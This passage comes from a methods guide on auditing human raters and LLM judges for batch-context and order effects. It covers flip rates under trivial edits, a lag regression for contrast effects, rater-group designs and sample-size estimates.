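3. Repeat one set of batches with trivial changes, such as renamed item labels or a reworded instruction. Also run the same prompts again unchanged.
4. Report the flip rate for new batches beside the largest flip rate from step 3. Also report how often batched decisions differ from single-item ones.
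5. Estimate b from the batched scores, using the quality measure from step 1.

Step 3 shows how much of the instability is unrelated to the other items. Xie and Alanwar recommend such comparisons, which need no human labels. With 1,000 outputs, a flip rate of 15% has a margin of error of at least two percentage points. The margin is larger than this minimum because outputs in the same batch share a context, so the evaluator should calculate it by resampling whole batches.

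For step 5, the evaluator can add the average quality of the rest of the batch to the lag regression:

score = constant + b × previous output + c × current output + d × average of the rest + error

A negative d means contrast with the set as a whole. The evaluator should also estimate b separately for small and large quality gaps.

Human raters may remember outputs they have already scored, so the audit needs different people for each order. Two groups can score the sample in the same order and a third group in a new one. Disagreement between the first two groups is ordinary noise, and any extra disagreement with the third is due to order. To estimate b, the evaluator can measure an output's quality by averaging the scores of people who saw it in other orders.

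The number of ratings needed to detect b depends on how noisy the ratings are. If the unexplained variation in scores is as large as the variation in quality, an 80% chance of detecting a b of −0.1 requires about 800 ratings, and the same chance of detecting −0.05 requires about 3,100. For an LLM judge whose unexplained variation is a quarter as large, about 50 ratings are enough to detect −0.1.

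If new batches change many more decisions than trivial edits do, but b and d are close to zero, balancing good and poor outputs will probably achieve little, and single-item prompts are the better choice. If b is clearly negative among human raters, separate orders will protect the systems' average scores, but outputs near a cut-off will still need a second rating in a different context.
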